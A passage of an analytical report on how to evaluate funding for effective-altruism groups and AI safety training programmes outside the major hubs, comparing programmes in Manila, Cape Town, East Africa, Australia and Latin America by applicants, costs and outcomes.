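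A one-year survey could miss much of what a general EA group achieves. Open Philanthropy estimated that two to four years often passed between someone first hearing of EA and becoming prominent enough for the advisers to recommend them, but Bergal has seen many people begin useful work on AI within a year. Enthusiasts are also more likely to reply to a survey, and people are poor judges of what they would have done otherwise. A recruit who moves to London may be counted in London's figures instead of those of the group that recruited them.

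A stronger test would compare applicants who narrowly won funding with those who narrowly missed it, because these groups should be similar in other ways. EAIF could justify lowering its bar if the funded groups went on to cause many more career changes, but if the rejected groups did nearly as well with volunteers, the money was adding little. Only EA Funds has the scores needed for this comparison, and it would have to keep in touch with the groups it rejected. Some of those would have found other donors, as EA Philippines did, which would make the comparison less clear.

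Science funders have tried this on a much larger scale. *Matthew effects and early-career setbacks in research funding* covers seven funders and more than 80,000 applications. Most of the programmes had no hard cutoff in their review scores, so the researchers had to use a looser version of the method. EAIF gets far fewer applications and has moved its bar several times. It would have to combine many years of decisions, and even then the result would apply only to groups near the bar.

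Staged grants need less data. A funder pays for six months or a year, agrees with the group beforehand on what to count, and increases the grant if the numbers are good. In 2022, EAIF's chair suggested small trial grants. But a funder that judged groups on a single year would sometimes drop a good group or increase funding for a mediocre one. If a group averages two career changes a year and they occur independently, it will have none in about 14% of years and four or more in another 14%. Following ten groups for three years would be far more informative, because they would produce about 60 career changes if the true average is two per group per year and about 30 if it is one. Course completions can be counted sooner, but organisers can raise them by admitting only people who are already keen.

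Places where funding stopped allow a before-and-after comparison. Groups could report course enrolments and career changes for the two years on either side of the cut, and CEA could add conference applications from the same country. A sharp fall would suggest that the money had mattered. If volunteers kept everything going, the funder was probably right to stop. The comparison could mislead, though, because funders tend to drop groups they already think are weak, and EAIF made its 2023 cuts when money was short everywhere. Career changes after the money stops may also result from earlier work. Data from similar groups that kept their funding over the same months would help to separate these effects.

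### The track-record problem

Most of this evidence can come only from groups that have already received funding. EAIF considers an applicant's track record, and CBG is closed to newcomers. A volunteer in Lagos with a full-time job will run fewer courses than a paid organiser in London, and so will have a shorter track record when both apply.

Research on science grants suggests that such gaps can grow without any difference in merit. One study compared early-career applicants just above and just below the funding threshold, and found that the winners received more than twice as much research money over the next eight years. The researchers found no evidence that work done with the first grant explained the winners' later success. The gap arose partly because unsuccessful applicants applied less often afterwards. If an organiser likewise gives up after one refusal, the funder will see no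 further applications from them and might conclude that there is no demand in that city.

Funders can't ignore track records, since most people who want to start a group have never run one and some will be bad at it. But they can judge those records against the resources each applicant had. Aaron Gertler made a similar point to Kaleem about individuals, saying that if two runners are level after a lap and one started 50 metres behind, that runner will probably win. For groups, this means comparing results per dollar and per hour, including volunteers' hours.

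Another remedy is to let people closer to the applicants choose who gets funded. *Far-off funders and effective global philanthropy* (2026), by a former grantmaker in global development, argues that funders in rich countries miss good organisations because neither side knows the other exists. It proposes giving money to people with long experience of a country to distribute there. The author admits having no empirical evidence that this works better, and local grantmakers can also favour friends and overlook good applicants. But they could judge a volunteer's record without a polished application.

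Funders could also advertise jobs instead of waiting for proposals. An organiser at EA Switzerland reports that nobody had applied for money to start the projects the group later launched, but when the group raised the money first and advertised a post, more than 30 people applied each time. A funder could, for example, advertise a one-year organising job in Nairobi and judge candidates on previous work of any kind. The funder would first have to decide which cities are promising.

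## What AI safety training outside the hubs has produced

AI safety training programmes are easier to assess than general EA groups. They take a fixed number of people for a fixed time, so organisers can count how many applied and how many finished and, with some effort, find out what they did next. Programmes have run in Manila, Cape Town, East Africa, India, Latin America and Australia.

### Moving, remote research and policy at home

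Someone who finishes a course in Manila or Nairobi can move to a hub, do research from home with a remote mentor, or work on AI policy in their own country.

People who want to move often need a visa. A 2026 summer fellowship in the Boston area accepts foreigners who are already studying in the United States but cannot sponsor visas (Opportunity Desk, 2026). Others are held back by money. A Brazilian organiser who worked on Condor Camp, a talent search among university students, wrote in 2023 that young people in poorer countries often help with family bills and can't put a career on hold for an unstable field. The organiser had also met people who emigrated for safety training and ended up making AI more capable at the big labs. The most talented people might have found a place abroad without any local programme.

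Remote research depends on mentors. SPAR, which pairs mentees with experienced researchers, listed 137 projects in spring 2026, but a local programme usually has to find its own mentors. WhiteBox Research, which members of EA Philippines founded in Manila in 2023, wanted mentors to meet one or two of its fellows online for about 45 minutes a week. According to Tan, one of the founders, it was still looking for two to four mentors after its first fellowship had begun. It eventually found three. Renan Araujo, who directed $12,000 to the project, had predicted in a comment on Manifund's *1.9 FTE for 9 months to pilot a training program in Manila* that finding experienced mentors would be the main challenge. A Southeast Asian apprenticeship in general AI research also had too little mentor time, as well as uneven commitment and a loss of momentum over a long timetable, according to Cahyawijaya's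 *Apprentice Program Retrospection*.

Computing power seems to matter less, at least for small projects. A fellowship in Cape Town set aside 2% of its budget for computing power, or about $410 per person, and a cloud company donated more.

A trained researcher who stays in their home country still needs an employer. A Brazilian researcher who surveyed Latin America in 2026 found no university lab there devoted to technical alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. In July 2026, the American research organisation FAR.AI opened its first office abroad, in Singapore, giving researchers in Southeast Asia a possible employer (*FAR.AI Establishes First International Office in Singapore*).

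Policy work at home needs no visa and little computing power, but few people earn a living from it. An AI safety organiser in Nigeria wrote in 2026 that no more than about ten people in Africa were doing such work, and that most of them did it alongside another job.

### Manila

WhiteBox trained people in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their answers. In its 2024 appeal on Manifund, it reported that 53 people applied for its first fellowship, which was part-time and lasted five months. It accepted 13, whose average age was 21, and 10 of them went on to the research phase. WhiteBox had raised $72,490 for this initial work, or about $5,600 per person accepted.

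Four fellows came third in a hackathon held by Apart Research, which runs short research competitions open to people around the world. Another fellow won a different one with a WhiteBox employee and a third person. Apart invited all five fellows to continue in its research programme. Tan later called Apart's competitions "a great global on-ramp". They also gave WhiteBox an outside assessment of work that only its own staff would otherwise have judged.

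WhiteBox had aimed higher than this. In its first proposal, it promised to produce at least three people who could do serious interpretability research, as shown, for example, by winning a place at MATS. In 2024 its staff also estimated a 75% chance that by the end of the year at least one fellow would get a research place, job or grant, at half time or more, that they would not have got without the programme. Their estimate before the invitations from Apart was 52%. Few programmes commit themselves so clearly in advance, although the same staff would have had to judge what fellows would have got without the programme.

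The Long-Term Future Fund gave WhiteBox $93,200 for a second cohort in September 2024. One of the founders now works for 80,000 Hours and describes WhiteBox in the past tense.

### Africa

The Cape Town fellowship attracted far more interest. AI Safety South Africa ran it from January to April 2026 on cooperative AI, the study of how AI systems deal with one another and with people. In their appeal on Manifund, the organisers reported over 1,000 applications before the deadline and a cost of about $20,500 per fellow, 46% of it for stipends. They had money for six fellows and room for fifteen. They eventually took ten, from eight countries, two of them in Africa, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close*.

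The fellowship received a thousand applications, including some from people from Oxford and Stanford, and offered a stipend and mentors from Google DeepMind and MIT. The number of applications is evidence that researchers will come to Cape Town for a good programme, but much weaker evidence of how many South Africans lack training. The organisers wanted to serve both groups, and presented the city as a cheaper alternative to Britain and the United States for researchers who have trouble with visas. At least one established programme has followed. *Apply to the Inaugural PIBBSS Winter Research Fellowship* announced that PIBBSS, which brings researchers from other disciplines into AI safety, had scheduled its first winter fellowship there for November 2026 to February 2027.

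The fellows produced research posters, and some presented their work to more than 80 guests. One project was a tool for testing whether AI agents can faithfully represent people's views in a group discussion. AI Safety South Africa's older work is more informative about later careers. Its director reported helping at least ten people decide to move into AI safety, including a MATS fellow and an engineer at the training organisation BlueDot Impact. The group had also run two introductory courses with over 100 participants each. If those ten people all came from the courses, they made up at most about one in twenty participants.

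Condor Camp held a camp in South Africa in November 2024 for about 25 people. In surveys it reported on Manifund, the number of participants who saw a lack of knowledge as a barrier fell from 15 before the camp to 8 after it, as one would hope after any course. The more useful results are that six participants were starting groups at two universities and about two worked on evaluations for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models.

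Volunteers ran a course in East Africa that the founders paid for themselves. Manifund's *AI Safety East Africa (AISEA)* reports over 150 applications in 2025, 40 learners and 22 graduates. The founders turned people away because they had too few facilitators. They asked for between $500 and $5,000, partly to finish projects learners had already begun. That is a good case for a small grant, but the only results so far are certificates and unfinished projects.

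ILINA, a Kenyan programme, also trains recent African graduates. Manifund's *ILINA Junior Research Fellowship* describes a "creditable record" of helping Africans into leading fellowships and AI governance organisations, but gives no numbers. In 2026 ILINA won approval for funding to pay each junior fellow $12,000, so that its stipends would be closer to those of similar fellowships elsewhere.

### Australia, India and Latin America

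The best follow-up on participants comes from a rich country, Australia, where the Technical Alignment Research Accelerator (TARA) held its first round in Sydney and Melbourne. TARA teaches on Saturdays for 14 weeks so that participants can keep their jobs. Local groups meet in person, and a teaching assistant helps them remotely. The material comes from ARENA, a five-week full-time course that many people can't take time off to attend. *Widening AI Safety's Talent Pipeline* (Gardner-Challis and Castaing, 2025) reports that the first round had 46 applicants and 21 participants, 19 of whom finished, and cost 899 Australian dollars per participant.

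An organiser added to the LessWrong copy of *Widening AI Safety's Talent Pipeline* that this figure would have been much higher without volunteers and free venues, but guessed that the format was still 5 to 15 times cheaper than an in-person fellowship.

By the end of the course, one participant had accepted a place on a research programme and three had found part-time safety work. *Zac Broeren's Quick takes* reports that 9 of the 15 graduates the organisers tracked got a fellowship or an AI safety role within a year. If the four graduates they didn't track got neither, the rate is 47% rather than 60%. Either rate is good for a cheap course, though some participants were already software engineers or machine-learning researchers and might have moved into AI safety anyway.

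TARA is now spreading to poorer countries. *Yanni Kyriacos's Quick takes* reports that about 75 people were accepted for the first round of 2026, across six cities including Manila. The second round targeted twelve cities, including Bangalore, Delhi and Hyderabad, though the final choice depended on the number and strength of applicants. Results from Manila would be more useful to funders than those from Sydney, where graduates have an easier job market and stronger passports.

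In India, Axiom Futures launched a two-month, full-time pilot fellowship in June 2024, with mentors from established AI safety organisations.

In Latin America, two of the best-known programmes have closed: Condor Camp, and a fellowship at the Mexican university ITAM. The Brazilian researcher who surveyed the region thought the largest surviving community was in Buenos Aires, with a couple of hundred members around the city's main university. It offers courses, weekly workshops on recent papers, and a six-month scholarship with a stipend and a mentor. Members have published on methods for supervising AI systems and on making tests for dangerous knowledge harder to cheat. Much of this research began in hackathons and appeared at workshops, and some of it had co-authors abroad. The researcher argued that the talent existed but had no permanent institution where weekend projects could grow into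 research programmes.

### Comparing the results

| Programme | Applicants | Places | Cost per place | Results reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WhiteBox, Manila, 2024 | 53 | 13 | about $5,600 | 5 invited to Apart's research programme |
| TARA, Sydney and Melbourne, 2025 | 46 | 21 | 899 Australian dollars | 9 of 15 tracked found a fellowship or role within a year |
| AI Safety East Africa, 2025 | over 150 | 40 | no outside funding | 22 finished |
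| Cooperative AI fellowship, Cape Town, 2026 | over 1,000 | 10 | about $20,500 | research posters |

Organisers supplied all these figures, and none includes a comparison group. The costs are not comparable because the Cape Town fellowship paid people to work for three months, while TARA asked for a deposit.

TARA came closest to estimating what would have happened without the course. Graduates put their chance of finishing the curriculum alone at 42% on average. If they were right, about 8 of the 19 would have finished anyway, and the course was responsible for the other 11. But they had just finished a course they liked, which may have biased their answers, and they were asked about completing the material, not about getting a job.

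There is also no good benchmark from the hubs or from richer universities. *Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative Retrospective 2025-2026* (Khire, yix and colleagues) reports that the American student group placed at least 15 members in AI safety roles in a year the group calls an outlier. That is more than any programme in the table, but the group could recruit from a large technical university. The Cape Town organisers have enough applicants to try the comparison with people who narrowly missed selection.

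### How the funding changed

The Brazilian organiser's 2023 account helps explain why so few of these programmes are old. Until November 2022, funders were willing to pay for experiments in countries with no AI safety community, where mistakes seemed unlikely to do much harm. After FTX collapsed that month, grantmakers became slower and more cautious, and many projects stalled or ended. Some received money months later, but by then the people meant to run them had taken other work. Professors in Brazil, India and Mexico were also warning students that AI safety resembled a doomsday cult.

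Interest began to recover in March 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and an open letter about the dangers of advanced AI. Extreme risks became much easier to discuss, and funding slowly returned for projects that met a higher standard. The organiser based this account on running Condor Camp and talking with dozens of people, and warned that it generalised across very different countries.

The recovery in funding helped AI safety more than general EA work. In Manila, EA Philippines lost its regular EAIF funding in September 2023. That November, the Long-Term Future Fund approved $61,460 for WhiteBox, an AI safety project whose founders had met through a general EA group.

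By late 2025, AI Safety South Africa had $117,000 from Open Philanthropy for general support and $134,000 from the UK AI Security Institute for research on evaluations. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund had given $30,000 towards the Cape Town fellowship, and the Cooperative AI Foundation had pledged $100,000. These grants show that a group with a track record can attract several funders at once. By comparison, the East African volunteers were asking for $500.

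The Latin American survey estimates that Coefficient Giving had given roughly $800,000 for AI safety capacity in the region. Even if all of it had come in 2025, it would have been about 0.5% of what the funder's capacity-building team gave away that year. Such a small share does not by itself prove that the funder missed grants worth making.

A May 2026 essay on the EA Forum predicted that a large increase in AI safety funding would go to people whom funders already know. It recommended that grantmakers judge the work itself, such as a governance document or a series of public talks, and send scouts to regions they rarely visit. The essay named no rejected applicants and gave no sources for its figures, but it stated the complaint clearly, and scouting would be cheap to try.

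### Policy and the argument over extinction risk

Several African programmes now focus on policy. ILINA asks its governance fellows for projects that would help African policymakers, for example by turning test results on AI systems into recommendations. The University of Cape Town and the Global Centre on AI Governance launched an African hub on AI safety, peace and security in September 2025 (TechAfrica News, *University of Cape Town Launches Landmark African Hub for AI Safety*, 2025). A separate pan-African fellowship graduated 55 people in early 2026. The fellowship's leader proposed judging it by decisions taken in ministries and regulators, "not by certificates" (allAfrica, *Nigeria*). That is the right test, but it is hard to apply because a decision usually has many causes and may come years after a course.

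Training is also not enough on its own, because governments have few posts for specialists in advanced AI. The 2026 survey found no working AI safety institute in Latin America. Most of the region's AI bills followed the European Union's law in regulating harmful uses, and none had a provision on losing control of an AI system. Brazil's bill went furthest, with rules on general-purpose models and on reporting serious incidents. Two Brazilian think tanks had proposed a national institute, but it had no budget or legal mandate.

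People disagree about whether extinction risk belongs on the regional agenda at all. Critics influenced by Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres argue that it draws money and attention away from people whom AI already harms, for instance through surveillance or biased systems. Others reply that countries outside the hubs can affect how the world governs catastrophic risks and should therefore take part. The students in South Africa who found it hard to explain AI safety alongside concerns about poverty and education had met a milder form of the critics' objection.

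The survey looked for common ground in "gradual disempowerment", the idea that people could slowly lose influence over the economy and the state as AI makes them less necessary. This resembles an older Latin American worry about depending on foreign technology. The Nigerian organiser made a related argument that weak regulators and cheap surveillance tools could erode human oversight in Africa well before any dramatic takeover.

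Some technical work fits both agendas. Researchers at Brazil's Federal University of Goiás built a test in English and Portuguese and found that whether a model refuses a harmful request can depend heavily on which minority the request targets. That finding is relevant both to people worried about discrimination and to people worried about unreliable safeguards. The disagreement is harder to avoid in policy work, which requires persuading officials who may distrust a programme funded almost entirely by American donors.

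### Whether the results would come in time

Investments that take years to produce results are worth less if advanced AI arrives soon. Suppose that a new researcher can add little after it arrives, and that a recruit takes one year to become useful in a hub and three years elsewhere (both figures are invented). If advanced AI arrives in 15 years, the hub recruit has 14 useful years and the distant recruit has 12. If it arrives in five years, the hub recruit has four and the distant recruit has two. If it arrives in three years, the distant recruit has none.

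The argument therefore depends on whether distance adds a delay. It may add little for training programmes. TARA's successful graduates found places within a year, and WhiteBox had ten people doing supervised research ten months after it started. Short timelines count more against general EA groups, whose recruits often take years to change careers, and against new institutions. Latin America's oldest AI safety efforts began in 2022 and have not yet produced a permanent lab.

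AI may also take over the work that juniors train on. WhiteBox's fellows practised on a published list of open problems, and well-defined problems like these are probably the easiest to give to an AI. That makes juniors who can do nothing else less valuable, though people still have to choose which problems matter and notice when a result is misleading. *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* argues that the field should recruit mid-career professionals, who might need only a week's reading and a weekend workshop. The estimate is a guess, but a recruit's experience and judgement matter more if AI does more of the routine research.

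Policy work has to fit legislative deadlines, which favours spending now. Brazil's lower house was expected to vote on its AI bill soon after the 2026 survey appeared, and someone who began training after the vote would be too late to influence it. But the Brazilian organiser had warned in 2023 that beginners who approach officials too early could put them off AI safety altogether, and advised starting with teaching and small study groups. A funder who wants policy results within a year or two would do better to pay people who already work in or near government than to start another introductory course. The Nigerian organiser, for example, also holds an appointment with the UN's telecommunications agency.
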